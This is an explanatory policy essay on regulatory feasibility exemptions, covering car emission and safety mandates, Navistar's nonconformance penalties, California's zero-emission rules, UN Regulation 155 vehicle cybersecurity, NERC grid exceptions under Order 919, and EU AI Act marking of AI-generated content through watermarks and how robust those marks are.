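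General Motors' experience with airbags is a better example of a firm losing money by taking a mandate seriously. In 1970 NHTSA ordered automatic protection for front-seat passengers by July 1973. General Motors put airbags in 1,000 test cars, ordered 100,000 crash sensors and offered airbags on some 1974 models. Meanwhile, NHTSA let car makers use a cheaper alternative, a device that stopped the car from starting until people buckled up. General Motors sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags, stopped offering the airbags, and joined the opposition to the rule. Weak demand and worries about the airbags' safety also contributed to the loss.

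Lee, Hounshell and Veloso object that Gerard and Lave's comparison of airbags with catalysts treats each technology as a "black box". A company that puts a device in a few thousand cars may still be years from a version that works for everybody. With only two mandates to compare, it is hard to say how much of the gap in timing came from credibility and how much from the engineering.

### Counting patents

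Lee and various co-authors tried to measure the research itself. For the study of emission controls, Lee and colleagues searched US patents by keyword and technical class, read the abstracts to remove irrelevant ones, and kept 2,098 that firms had applied for between 1970 and 1998. They measured how strict the rules were using official estimates of what emission devices cost, with a lag because firms do research before a limit applies. Their regressions also controlled for car patents in general and let the effect of strictness differ between periods.

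The number of patents per year rose sharply in the early 1970s, fell from the middle of the decade, stayed below 50 until the late 1980s and then rose again.

| Period | What the rules did | Change in patents for each unit of compliance cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–73 | The 1970 Act demanded 90% cuts | About 6% more |
| 1974–77 | Repeated delays | No clear effect |
| 1978–81 | New, later timetable, then the strict limits | About 1% fewer, weakly significant |
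| 1982–89 | No new limits | No clear effect |
| 1990–93 | The 1990 amendments demanded further cuts | About 0.3% more |

So strict new laws were associated with more patents, but periods of delay were not, for both car makers and suppliers. *Forcing technological change* (Lee, Veloso and colleagues, 2010), a companion study that also used interviews and engineers' conference papers, found that suppliers were important sources of innovation in the 1970s and that car makers gradually took the lead.

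The negative figure for 1978–81 is the best evidence here of an effect of deferral, but it's weak. It disappears in the regression that tracks the 15 most active firms individually. Lee and colleagues offer the 1977 delay as one possible explanation, but they also suggest that the industry had already developed the three-way catalyst and had less left to invent. Patenting began to fall after the earlier postponements but before Congress approved the delay in August 1977.

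Lee and colleagues also added 6,357 safety patents and used a single measure of compliance cost for the whole period from 1968. In this analysis, higher costs went with more safety patents, particularly for airbags, but had no significant link with emission-control patents. They attribute the missing link to the quiet 1980s diluting the average, which is plausible, but it means the main result depends on how the years are divided. The airbag result also suggests that a mandate can encourage research even when it fails for years to get the product into cars.

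### What the counts can't settle

A patent count misses inventions that firms keep secret, and it gives a minor improvement the same weight as the three-way catalyst. Lee and colleagues acknowledge these familiar problems. A few others are more specific to this case.

The main regression for emission controls appears to use yearly totals, since the average observation is 68 patents. That gives roughly 30 data points to estimate about 14 coefficients, and the striking result for 1970–73 rests on four of those points. Lee and colleagues also assumed that device costs stayed constant from 1970 to 1972, so their measure can register little change in regulation during those years.

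The antitrust settlement of 1969 ended the car makers' agreement to share emission patents without royalties, which gave each firm a new reason to patent its inventions. Some of the rise in patents in the early 1970s could therefore reflect a change in patenting habits. The study also lacks a comparison group of similar car makers that were free of strict limits, because foreign firms that sold cars in America had to meet them too. Lee and colleagues found that American firms' patenting responded to the 1970 Act even after they controlled for foreign patents, but this result was only weakly significant in the main version of their analysis.

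Later studies of other rules reached similar conclusions. In a firm-level study of patents from 2000 to 2016, Rozendaal found that standards were a very robust driver of clean car inventions, especially electric and hydrogen ones, while fuel prices before tax were not. UCLA Anderson Review's *Strict Emissions Rules in China Spur Automotive Innovations* describes a study that found more car-related patents after China tightened its standards. It seems safe to say that strict standards tend to increase patenting, but it is much less certain how much of that increase is lost when a standard is delayed.

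This evidence doesn't answer the complaint that the rules cost too much. The EPA estimated that the equipment for a 90% cut added about $746 to each car, or over $7 billion a year for ten million cars. Economists such as Palmer, Oates and Portney doubt that innovation repays such costs. Patents can't be used to judge whether the rules were worth the cost, because they don't measure the value of cleaner air and, as Lee and colleagues concede, firms may have diverted the money from other research.

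### Paying to miss a standard

Congress tried an alternative to free deferral in the 1977 amendments. If a heavy-duty truck engine misses a new limit, its maker may keep selling it by paying a nonconformance penalty on each engine, similar to the fee in the research model. The D.C. Circuit explains in Rogers (2013), *Daimler Trucks North America LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency*, that the penalty must depend on how far the engine exceeds the limit, rise over time, and remove any competitive disadvantage to firms that comply. Engines above an upper limit cannot be sold even with a penalty. The EPA adds in *Nonconformance Penalties for On-Highway Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines* (2012) that without these penalties it might have to set more cautious standards.

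The EPA offered these penalties several times between 1985 and 2002 with little trouble, but a 2001 rule caused problems. It required truck engines to cut nitrogen oxides by 95% by 2010, to 0.20 grams per brake-horsepower-hour (a unit of engine work). No technology could do that when the EPA adopted the rule. Most manufacturers chose selective catalytic reduction, which cleans the exhaust with a catalyst and a fluid carried on the truck. They spent "hundreds of millions of dollars" on it, according to a statement quoted in Legal Newsline's *EPA reversed again in federal court*.

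Navistar instead tried to form less nitrogen oxide in the first place by feeding some exhaust back into the engine. By 2010 its engines were still above 0.20, but it could sell them legally by using credits it had saved from earlier, cleaner production. In October 2011 it told the EPA that it might have only three or four months of credits left, according to Equipment World's *Court rejects EPA's Navistar engine exemption*. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that Navistar said it would have to stop making its largest trucks and engines for the American market unless it was allowed to pay a penalty.

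In January 2012 the EPA issued an interim rule, effective immediately, that let manufacturers sell engines emitting up to 0.50 grams if they paid a penalty of up to $1,919 per engine. The agency based the penalty on a nearly worst-case estimate of how much more it costs to build and run an engine that emits 0.20 grams than one that emits 0.50. According to DieselNet, rivals objected that the penalty was too low compared with the cost of their catalysts. Part of the difference arose because the penalty covered only the reduction from 0.50 to 0.20 grams, while the rivals had paid for a whole new system.

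But the EPA's own estimate was also unreliable. When the agency issued the final rule that September, it nearly doubled the maximum fee to $3,775, mainly because commenters had supplied better information on the prices of fuel and exhaust fluid. If the second figure was right, the first had undercharged Navistar by up to $1,856 an engine, which could have given it an advantage over the compliant firms the fee was meant to protect.

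Mack, Volvo, Daimler and Cummins sued over the interim rule and won on procedural grounds in *Mack Trucks, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Circuit, 2012). The EPA had skipped the usual public notice and comment, claiming "good cause" because Navistar's credits were running out. The court found no good cause and struck the rule down. It voiced concerns about whether Navistar deserved relief and whether the penalty was high enough, but didn't decide either question.

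The court threw out the final rule too, in December 2013. The EPA's regulations allowed penalties only if "substantial work will be required" to meet a limit, and the rivals pointed out that most of the industry had already done the work. The EPA replied that a laggard is, almost by definition, a firm whose rivals have managed to comply. That is a sensible reading of the law's purpose, but the EPA had never before offered penalties after a limit took effect. The court rejected the rule because the EPA had reworded the test without warning anyone.

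By then it hardly mattered, because Navistar had announced in July 2012 that it would adopt the same catalytic method as everyone else. Its own approach wasn't working, and it had withdrawn an application to certify a 0.20 gram engine after the EPA questioned the design. The switch therefore can't be credited only to the penalty or to the court's decision a few weeks before the announcement. The episode shows that rivals who have already complied are effective at policing a deferral, because they have money at stake and know what compliance costs.

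### California's moving target

In 1990 California required that cars with no exhaust emissions make up 2% of the largest car makers' sales in the state in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. In practice that meant battery cars. The Air Resources Board reviewed progress every few years and repeatedly found that batteries were not good or cheap enough.

| Review | What the board changed | Research that the new terms supported |
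|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Dropped the quotas before 2003 | Trials of cars with advanced batteries, under agreements with the car makers |
| 1998 | Let very clean petrol cars earn up to 6 of the 10 percentage points | Better catalysts and fuel systems |
| 2001 | Let hybrids and similar cars earn another 2 points | Hybrids |
| 2003 | Moved the start to 2005 and added an option based on small numbers of fuel-cell cars | Hydrogen fuel cells |
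| 2008 | Cut the requirement for 2012–14 from 25,000 zero-emission cars to 7,500, with plug-in hybrids making up the difference | Plug-in hybrids |
| 2012 | Set quotas that would reach about 15% of sales by 2025 | Mass-market battery cars |

A paper on the National Academies website calls the 1990 rule "a good example of overreach", because car makers could not comply at a reasonable price. The rule was certainly wrong as a forecast of batteries in 1998. Lee and colleagues judge it more favourably, saying that it also encouraged very clean petrol cars and hybrids. Both assessments can be correct. Each review replaced the original demand with a different one, so car makers usually had to do something in return for a deferral.

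The drawback was that the favoured technology kept changing. A company that had built a battery car for the 1998 quota found, within a few years, that cleaner petrol cars or a handful of fuel-cell prototypes would satisfy the requirement. It's also hard to know how much credit California deserves for the progress in technology. Toyota first sold its Prius hybrid in Japan, in 1997, and the use of lithium-ion batteries in laptops and phones did much to make them cheaper. In 2022 the board was confident enough to require that all new cars be zero-emission or plug-in hybrids by 2035. Congress and President Trump revoked the federal permission for that rule in June 2025, and California sued.

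### The rollbacks of 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 the EPA repealed all its greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks, arguing mainly that the Clean Air Act gave it no authority to regulate vehicles to address climate change. Unlike every delay of the 1970s, the repeal leaves firms with no date to prepare for unless a court or a later government restores the rule.

The EU made smaller changes. Its rules required car makers to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of their new cars by 15% from 2021 levels, starting in 2025, or pay €95 per car for each gram over the target. In 2025 the EU let them average their results over 2025 to 2027. A company that sells a million cars and misses the target by 10 grams in 2025 would have owed €950 million. It can now avoid the fine by beating the target by enough in 2026 and 2027, so research that lowers emissions can still save it money. In December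 2025 the European Commission also proposed weakening the 2035 target from a 100% cut to 90%, with car makers offsetting the rest through low-carbon steel and cleaner fuels.

There is little evidence from the 1970s on whether such changes hurt the firms that had invested. Judge Leventhal had feared they would hurt whichever company was ahead in 1973, but General Motors' catalysts also saved fuel, which customers would pay for whatever the limits were. Navistar's rivals had a stronger case, since lower nitrogen oxide emissions give buyers no such benefit, but the courts never had to measure the rivals' losses.

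The recent losses are much larger. In October 2025 General Motors announced a $1.6 billion charge for cutting back its electric car plans, citing looser emission rules and the end of tax credits for buyers. Ford announced about $19.5 billion in charges that December, and it also blamed weak demand and high costs. These charges had several causes, and some of the investment might have been a mistake under any rules.

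The market for compliance credits gives a clearer measure. Companies that beat a standard can sell credits to those that miss it, and Tesla earned almost $2.8 billion from such sales in 2024, under schemes in several countries. In July 2025 Congress cut the fine for missing US fuel-economy standards to zero. Rivals then had no financial reason to buy fuel-economy credits, so a company that had built more efficient cars partly to sell those credits lost that income almost immediately.

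## Cybersecurity exceptions for existing vehicles and grid equipment

Cybersecurity rules are hard to apply to old designs, because a weakness may lie in electronics that engineers chose years before anyone required them to plan for hackers. A car model often stays in production for most of a decade, and some power grid equipment runs for much longer. The feasibility exemptions for vehicles and the grid therefore mainly protect products that predate the rule. Old hardware often can't run new security methods, so full compliance usually has to wait until someone replaces it.

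### Approving the company, then the vehicle

UN Regulation 155 sets cybersecurity requirements for cars, vans, lorries, buses and trailers with electronic controls. National approval authorities apply it. Under the January 2025 version, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), a manufacturer needs two approvals. (UNECE is the UN Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts the negotiations on vehicle rules.)

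The first approval covers the company. The company must have a cybersecurity management system, which is a set of procedures for finding risks, testing vehicles, watching for attacks and responding to them. These procedures must cover each vehicle type from development until the last vehicle of that type leaves the road. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts up to three years, which it can withdraw if the company no longer meets the requirements.

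The second approval covers each vehicle type, meaning vehicles that share a name and the essentials of their electronic design. The manufacturer assesses the risks to the type and protects against them. The regulation lists countermeasures and threats, such as forged software updates or a malicious device in the diagnostic port. The authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer did not assess the risks completely or did not test adequately.

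### Designs older than the rule

A car designed in 2018 can't have followed a management system that the company set up in 2021. More research couldn't fix this, because the requirement is partly about how the company developed the car. Paragraph 7.3.1 deals with the problem for types first approved before 1 July 2024. If the manufacturer could show the authority that a type "could not be developed in compliance with" its management system, it then had to show that it had "adequately considered" cybersecurity while developing the type.

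The application still had to include the company's certificate, so the paragraph seems to excuse how an old vehicle was developed while requiring the company to have a proper system by the time it applies. UNECE also lets manufacturers assess risks retrospectively, as they would usually need to for an older design.

Under paragraph 7.3.4, a manufacturer must normally protect the vehicle with every listed countermeasure that is relevant to a risk it has found. For the older types, it may use "another appropriate mitigation" if a listed countermeasure is technically infeasible. For example, an old control unit might lack the computing power to check that messages are genuine, so the manufacturer might block outside messages before they reach it. The manufacturer assesses feasibility itself and must give that assessment to the authority.

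The regulation defines 13 terms, but not "technically not feasible", "adequately" or "appropriate". It doesn't specify whether a manufacturer can count a costly countermeasure as infeasible, or whether it should compare itself with the best firm or a typical one. National authorities could easily give different answers. To limit this, each authority must upload its methods and minimum performance levels to a shared database at least 14 days before it first grants an approval under them. Other authorities can comment, and a UN working group settles any remaining disagreements.

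The clause is otherwise fairly narrow. Older vehicle types still need an exhaustive risk assessment and security tests, and the manufacturer must confirm at least once a year that its countermeasures still work.

A manufacturer that changes an approved vehicle can often get an extension of the existing approval instead of a new one, but the original wording left unclear which terms would apply to an extension after July 2024. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022) describes a clarifying amendment that applied the easier terms to older types "and for each extension thereof", and records that the UN's vehicle forum put the same words into its official guidance in June 2022.

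An older type can therefore keep these easier terms for as long as the company makes it, unless the company changes the electronics so much that it becomes a new type. (Grandfathering in AI law depends on a similar test.) The easier terms give manufacturers a reason to patch an old design instead of replacing it. But security could have been worse if every update had ended them, because a manufacturer might have left a known weakness alone to avoid seeking approval from scratch.

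The 2025 version also extends the clause to motorcycles and similar vehicles, with the same terms for types first approved before July 2029.

### The EU and British dates

The EU and Britain chose different dates for making the regulation compulsory. The Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority, lists the EU dates in its guide *Cyber Security and Software Updating* (2026). The Department for Transport's *GB type approval scheme* (2025) lists the British dates as part of the government's plans following a consultation.

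| | EU | Britain, as planned in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New types | July 2022 | June 2026 |
| Existing types | July 2024 | June 2027, or June 2028 for vehicles that several companies build in stages |
| Small production runs | July 2024 for new types, July 2026 for existing ones | Exempt |

The transition clause stopped applying to newly approved types on 1 July 2024, six days before existing types in the EU needed approval. So manufacturers of older models had two years after the first EU deadline to get approval on the easier terms.

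Some manufacturers withdrew models instead. In 2024 Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan and most versions of its 718 sports car in the EU because their older electronics didn't meet the regulation. It kept selling the petrol Macan elsewhere, including in the United States. Porsche could have applied under the transition clause, so the withdrawals suggest that the clause didn't offer older models an easy exemption. They don't prove that compliance was technically impossible, because Porsche was already replacing the petrol Macan with an electric one, and a few more years of sales may not have justified the cost of new electronics.

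Britain had proposed February 2026 for new vehicle types. In the consultation, 13 respondents supported that date, eight opposed it and nine didn't know, but the government still delayed it by four months. Manufacturers and trade associations had argued that only companies with approval elsewhere could meet the February date. That argument supports judging feasibility by the typical firm rather than the best one. They also feared that the Vehicle Certification Agency would be too busy to approve vehicles in time. When an authority must approve a product before it can be sold, a shortage of staff at that authority can make a deadline infeasible.

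Britain gives manufacturers nearly four more years than the EU for new vehicle types and nearly three more for existing ones, but this extra time may be less generous than it looks. Regulation 155's transition clause covers only approvals first issued before July 2024. On a plain reading, a company that gets its first approval under the regulation in 2026 can't use the clause, so it would have no right to substitute another countermeasure on grounds of infeasibility alone.

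### "Reasonable business judgment" on the power grid

In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and regional bodies handle most enforcement.

In its first cybersecurity standards, submitted in 2006, NERC told electricity companies to use "reasonable business judgment" when applying them. NERC's guidance explained that courts generally override a company's judgment only in extreme circumstances. When FERC (2008) approved the standards, it ordered NERC to remove the phrase. An attack on one company can spread through the grid, so a company that considers only its own interests will spend too little on protection. Tampa Electric had warned that companies without this leeway might have to buy expensive controls that added no security. FERC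 replied that companies could still consider cost when choosing between methods of compliance, but that business convenience couldn't excuse them from complying.

FERC did accept a narrower excuse. A few of the standards applied only where "technically feasible", which NERC described as a "can/cannot" question about the equipment a company already had. FERC thought this was justified for long-lived equipment that predated modern cyber threats, but it wanted a formal process. Two years later, it approved one in its *Order Approving Technical Feasibility Exception Procedures and Ordering Compliance Filing* (2010). The order described the Technical Feasibility Exception as "an alternative obligation" that required a company to protect the grid to "an equal or greater degree" by other means.

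This is demanding and perhaps a little contradictory. If another measure protects the grid just as well, it is hard to see why the standard should require the first one.

### Getting an exception, step by step

NERC's *Appendix 4D to the Rules of Procedure* (2016) sets out the process:

1. The company checks that the requirement allows exceptions. ReliabilityFirst's *CIP Technical Feasibility Exception (TFE)*, a guide by one of the regional bodies, lists 12 parts of the standards that do.
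2. The company applies to its regional body. It lists the devices, the reason they can't comply, the compensating measures and the dates for completing them. A senior manager has to sign the application. One application can cover many devices.
3. The regional body has 60 days to decide, which it can extend, and may inspect the equipment. The company has the burden of proof. It is safe from penalties while it waits, unless the regional body refuses the request and finds that it was fraudulent or in bad faith.
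4. After a refusal, the company normally has 61 to 91 days before it faces enforcement. After an approval, it must carry out the compensating measures on schedule.
5. The company reports any important change within 60 days, and auditors may check its measures. If it neglects them, it must report itself and can face enforcement of the original requirement.
6. NERC sends FERC an annual report with totals and trends. The individual applications and decisions stay confidential.

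Besides engineering limits, a company can argue that compliance would endanger people, make the grid less reliable, break another law, or take longer than the deadline allows. It can also argue that the cost would "far exceed the benefits", for instance if it would have to scrap equipment with many years of use left. OSHA's feasibility test for workplace dust and lead didn't allow that comparison.

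FERC originally wanted a plan and a timetable for ending each exception, unless the company could justify going without one. By 2016 the procedure let regional bodies approve exceptions with no expiry date. Only companies whose exceptions had an expiry date had to work towards full compliance, or do "research and analysis" to that end.

### What the counts show

The Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's publication, summarises NERC's figures for the year to June 2015. NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Wide-Area Analysis of Technical Feasibility Exceptions* (2024) gives those for the year to June 2024.

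| | Year to June 2015 | Year to June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| New requests approved | 342 | 31 |
| New requests refused | 2 | 2 |
| Amendments approved | 911 | 47 |
| Amendments refused | 3 | 5 |
| Active exceptions | Over 4,300 in September 2015 | 329 in June 2024 |

The number of active exceptions fell by more than 90%, mostly because NERC had rewritten its cybersecurity standards, not because companies had solved the technical problems. Over 82% of the exceptions, or roughly 3,500, were to lapse when the new version took effect in 2016, because it contained no comparable requirement that allowed an exception. These made up nearly nine-tenths of the fall. The figures don't separate requirements that NERC dropped or reworded from any that it kept without an exception. A regulator can therefore greatly reduce its count of exceptions without any device becoming more secure.

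The refusals are also less informative than they look, because none of the seven in the year to June 2024 involved a regional body rejecting a company's claim that it couldn't comply. Three were for wrong device counts, and in two cases the company decided that its devices didn't need an exception. Another company had applied to the wrong regional body, and one refusal was an accident.

There are at least two explanations. Regional bodies may have approved nearly anything, or companies may have applied only when they had a good case. The type of equipment gives some support to the second explanation. NERC lists "not technically possible" as the reason for 294 of the 329 active exceptions and excessive cost for only three. The most common exceptions, 140 in all, are from the requirement to limit failed login attempts or raise an alert after too many. An inspector can check fairly easily whether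 a device has that function, and many simple grid devices don't.

The 329 exceptions belonged to 94 companies and covered 11,051 devices. Companies typically compensated by isolating devices from other networks, tightening firewalls, restricting physical access and monitoring logins. NERC reports that these measures gave security comparable to full compliance and did not harm grid reliability. That conclusion came from informed experts at NERC and the regional bodies, but it isn't an independent test because those organizations had designed the process and approved the exceptions.

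### What the counts leave out

These figures can't show whether the exceptions delayed better technology. The electricity companies that apply for exceptions mostly buy their equipment from manufacturers, which would have to do the research. A manufacturer that never added a login limit to its device doesn't appear in NERC's data. There is also no comparison group of similar equipment without exceptions.

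The terms gave companies little reason to press their suppliers for compliant equipment. Only four of the 329 exceptions had a future expiry date, so under NERC's procedure companies apparently had no duty to work towards compliance for the other 325. Companies ended 44 exceptions that year, mostly because they had replaced old equipment with new models that could comply. This is encouraging because it means compliant products had come onto the market. But companies were replacing equipment on its normal schedule, and the same thing might have happened without any rule.

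Exceptions for new purchases are a bigger concern. FERC defended the exception as a way to avoid scrapping old equipment, but the Edison Electric Institute, a trade association of electricity companies, later gave the example of a company that installs a new door-control panel and needs the same exception it has for its existing panels. That company has chosen to buy a device that can't comply. There may be no compliant panel on the market, but manufacturers have less reason to develop one if companies can count on an exception.

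In the earlier research model, g was the chance that the authority would excuse a firm that failed to comply. For grid companies that applied in 2014–15, that chance was above 99%. The compensating measures worked somewhat like a fee, because they cost money and a compliant device would make some of them unnecessary. Whether the measures encouraged research depends on how much more electricity companies would have paid for compliant devices, which the annual reports don't cover.

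### Order 919

In 2024 NERC proposed replacing "where technically feasible" with "per system capability". A company would decide for itself that a system couldn't perform a required action, choose an equally effective alternative and keep records for auditors. NERC included the change in a package of updates that make it easier to use virtual machines, which are software versions of physical computers. The new phrase would replace the old one in nine requirements and be added to six others that had never allowed exceptions.

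FERC (2026) approved the package in Order 919 in March 2026, after hearing the industry's objections to the existing process. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid across a large part of central North America, complained of a long, multi-step procedure. The Edison Electric Institute pointed out that a company had to seek approval again when it added a device to an existing exception, even if its protective measures stayed the same, and argued that the wait could delay security improvements. NERC added that requests had fallen sharply, so the process now achieved less for the effort it took.

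Commenters also thought some form of exception was still necessary. Satellite clocks and door-control panels can't meet some of the requirements. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal electricity supplier, warned that replacing old equipment immediately could stop a security control from working with other systems.

FERC accepted these points and dropped the approval requirement. But it rejected the suggestion from the Edison Electric Institute and NERC to rely on audits alone, because an audit might come too late to reveal how many exceptions companies were using, and there was no record yet of how companies would use exceptions they judged for themselves. FERC also noticed that the duty to provide an alternative safeguard appeared in NERC's arguments for the change but not in the standards, so a company could have read the new phrase as permission to do nothing.

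It therefore ordered NERC to do three things:

- write clear criteria for using the exception, including the records a company must keep and its duty to put an alternative safeguard in place;
- require every company that uses the exception to report the requirement, the reason and the alternative safeguard;
- send FERC an annual report with anonymous totals, the types of equipment and the kinds of safeguard.

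NERC can choose where to write the criteria and can ask for less detail about existing exceptions. It had to have the programme ready for companies that adopt the new standards early, which they could first do in late November 2026. On FERC's timetable, the standards become compulsory in July 2028, and the first annual report is due a year later. FERC may therefore not get its first full account of the exceptions until mid-2029, although some companies could start using them in 2026.

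The new wording could be stricter in one way, because "system capability" seems to cover only what a device can do, whereas the old procedure also accepted arguments about cost, safety and other laws. In June 2024, 35 of the 329 exceptions rested on reasons other than technical impossibility, mostly that compliance was "operationally infeasible". NERC's criteria will determine whether these exceptions can continue.

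In 2008, FERC told NERC to report on efforts to end reliance on exceptions. The minimum contents of the new report don't include those efforts, and the order doesn't require companies to plan for full compliance. The older process had already weakened the requirement to plan for full compliance by allowing exceptions with no expiry date. Under the new process, companies' main incentive to install better equipment will be the cost of the alternative safeguards.

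### Approval or self-assessment

The industry has sometimes preferred outside approval to judging for itself. In 2009 NERC tried to leave two requirements out of the approval process, one on physical barriers around equipment and one on installing security updates. Both already let companies use alternatives without permission. The Edison Electric Institute and two other trade associations objected because a company would learn whether its alternative was good enough only when an auditor visited, and by then it might have been in breach for years. FERC put both requirements back into the process.

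So approval benefits the applicant as well as the public, because it removes the risk of a later penalty. This benefit is greatest when a rule is new and nobody knows what auditors will accept. By 2025 companies and regional bodies had handled thousands of similar requests, so companies could predict the answer and no longer gained much from asking.

In 2014–15 the regional bodies refused two of 344 new requests. Suppose both refusals stopped a bad exception and the reviews did no other good. As a rough estimate, the approval process would then be worthwhile only if a bad exception did at least 172 times as much harm as an average review cost, including the cost of delay. That is conceivable on a power grid because a successful attack could do enormous damage, but most bad exceptions would never lead to one.

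The refusal rate probably understates the value of the reviews. A company that expects an expert to read its application will prepare it more carefully and may drop a weak claim. Regional bodies could also ask for better safeguards before approving a request, and the refusal rate doesn't include those improvements. If companies start making weaker claims once they no longer need approval, the reviews were preventing more than the refusal rate showed.

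The vehicle rule avoids much of this cost because the authority already examines every vehicle type and can consider the manufacturer's feasibility assessment during that examination. One decision may cover hundreds of thousands of identical cars. A grid company may have many kinds of devices but only a few of each kind, so separate reviews cost more per device protected.

| | Vehicles under Regulation 155 | Grid exception with approval | Grid exception under Order 919 |
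|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges feasibility | The manufacturer, then the authority before it approves the type | The regional body | The company, and perhaps an auditor later |
| What the firm owes | Another appropriate countermeasure | Compensating measures with comparable security | An alternative safeguard, under criteria that NERC writes |
| When it ends | When the electronics change enough to make a new type | On an expiry date if there is one, otherwise usually when the company replaces the device | No end date in the order |
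| What the authority learns | The full assessment, before sale | The full application, before approval | A short report from each company that uses the exception |

All three keep the details from the public, with good reason, because a list of devices that can't block repeated password guesses would help an attacker. But secrecy also excludes the people best placed to dispute a claim of infeasibility, such as the suppliers and rivals who disputed such claims in the car emissions cases. A manufacturer that sells a compliant door-control panel can't challenge the claim that no such panel will work if it doesn't know which companies have made it.

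MISO suggested a partial remedy, a central list of equipment that has often failed to meet the requirements and the safeguards that regional bodies had accepted for it. It argued that companies could then end their exceptions as better products appeared. FERC didn't require the list, but its order leaves NERC free to create one. If NERC described only general types of equipment and shared the list with manufacturers, the manufacturers would learn which missing functions customers need, while attackers would learn little about any particular site.

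## Marking AI-generated content as far as technically feasible

Under Order 919, grid companies will judge for themselves what their old equipment can do. AI providers make a similar judgement under Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which requires them to mark AI-generated content, but the marking methods they assess are new and still changing.

### What the duty requires

Besides marking its output, a provider must give people a way to detect the mark. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published in July, explain that doing only one of these is a breach. They also define the four qualities that Article 50(2) demands:

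- An *effective* solution finds the provider's marks and lets people tell its AI-generated content from other content.
- A *reliable* one does this accurately under normal conditions, across everything the system generates.
- A *robust* one stays accurate after common alterations and deliberate attacks.
- An *interoperable* one works with other providers' solutions, whichever marking technique each of them uses.

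Providers must meet all four as far as technically feasible. Of the five choices in a feasibility test, the Commission is clearest about the date. It counts only methods that work with "currently available technology, methods, and engineering practices", so a provider needn't use anything not yet developed. The EPA's 1985 diesel limit, by contrast, relied on a filter that engineers still had to perfect.

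The Commission also treats feasibility as objective, meaning it doesn't depend on one provider's resources. A start-up can't call a method infeasible on the grounds that only a large company could have built it. But it can rely on a watermark that the underlying model's developer has already built in, or buy one from a specialist.

Providers can take cost into account, but cost alone doesn't seem to be an exemption. In its guidelines, the European Commission accepts cost as a reason not to mark content mainly where marking would also bring little benefit, as with technical documents that never leave a company. The provider of a consumer chatbot could hardly use that argument. The guidelines aren't binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give the final interpretation of the law.

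### The available methods

The simplest mark is metadata, which the provider signs cryptographically so that software can detect whether anyone has altered it. Camera makers already use an open standard, C2PA, for this. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, interprets the metadata measures in the EU's Code of Practice as referring to C2PA. Metadata clearly identifies content as AI-generated while it remains attached, but a screenshot doesn't preserve it.

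A watermark in an image or recording changes the content itself by amounts too small for people to notice. Typically, one neural network adds a pattern and another detects it, and developers train both on cropped, compressed or otherwise damaged copies. An image has so many pixels that the pattern can survive losing some of them.

A text watermark is embedded in the choice of words. A language model writes one token at a time, and when several tokens would do equally well, as is often the case, it uses a random number to choose between them. SynthID-Text, which Google published in 2024, bases the choice on a secret key and the few preceding tokens instead. The model draws several candidate tokens, scores each one using the key, and tends to pick one with a higher score. Anyone with the key can recompute the scores and check whether high ones appear more often than they would by chance. Anthropic's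 *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of this method for Claude models.

The provider can also keep a record of what it generates. It might log the text or store a fingerprint, a condensed description that it can later compare with a suspicious image. This works without changing the content and could identify even a short message. But the provider has to store a vast amount of its users' material, which creates privacy risks.

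### Why text is hardest

The simplest version of SynthID-Text shows the problem. The model draws two candidate tokens, the key gives each a score of 0 or 1, and the higher score wins. In ordinary text, about half the tokens would score 1 by chance. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, give the share in watermarked text as:

1/2 + (1 − C)/4

C is the chance that both candidates are the same token. If two words are equally likely, C is 0.5 and the share rises to 62.5%. If the model is 99% sure of the next word, C is about 0.98 and the share is only 50.5%. A predictable sentence therefore provides almost no evidence of a watermark, and a detector needs many tokens to distinguish a small excess from chance.

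Editing greatly increases the length of text needed for detection. In the version Delbianco and colleagues simulated, each score depends on a token and the four before it, so changing one token can spoil five scores. If a user replaces a fraction d of the tokens at random, each score survives with probability (1 − d)⁵, which is 59% when 10% are replaced. Because the detector can't identify the spoiled scores, they dilute the rest, and the text must be almost three times as long (1/0.59²) to give the same confidence.

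Their formula implies that a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate needs about 440 tokens of fairly varied text to catch 95% of unedited marked passages, and about 1,250 tokens if a user has replaced a tenth of the tokens. In their example of more predictable text, both figures are about four times as high.

Users can also avoid the mark entirely by asking a second model to paraphrase the text, or by downloading an open model and running it without the key. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2024 that an attacker who can judge the quality of a text and generate rewrites can remove any watermark that preserves quality. Delbianco and colleagues point out that this result rules out an unremovable watermark but doesn't make every watermark useless.

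### How well the marks survive

Results are most encouraging for images, though some of the tests are lenient. The method in *ONRW* (2026) recovered over 95% of the hidden bits on average after cropping, rotation, resizing, JPEG compression and changes in brightness, whereas guessing would recover 50%. But the method's developers ran these tests, and *SynthID-Image* (2025), which describes Google's image watermark, criticises the common practice of testing each alteration at only one strength. A watermark that survives light compression might not survive heavy compression.

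Neural codecs are a newer problem for audio watermarks. A neural codec compresses a recording into a compact code and then generates a new version from it. The new version can sound much the same but lack the watermark. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) compares an existing method, AudioSeal, with a new one, DeltaMark, using codecs that DeltaMark wasn't trained on. The table shows these results alongside those of two studies of text.

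| Watermark | What happened to the content | Marked items detected |
|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal | MP3 or AAC compression | 100% |
| AudioSeal | DAC, a neural codec, at three settings | 55%, 77% and 91% |
| AudioSeal | TiCodec, another neural codec | 0% |
| DeltaMark | MP3 or AAC compression | 100% |
| DeltaMark | DAC at the same settings | 97% to 99.5% |
| DeltaMark | TiCodec | 7% |
| SynthID-Text, 200 tokens | Nothing | 39% |
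| SynthID-Text, 400 tokens | Nothing | 56% to 59% |
| Simulated text watermark, 200 tokens | 10% of tokens replaced | 24% |
| Simulated text watermark, 3,200 tokens | 10% of tokens replaced | 90% |

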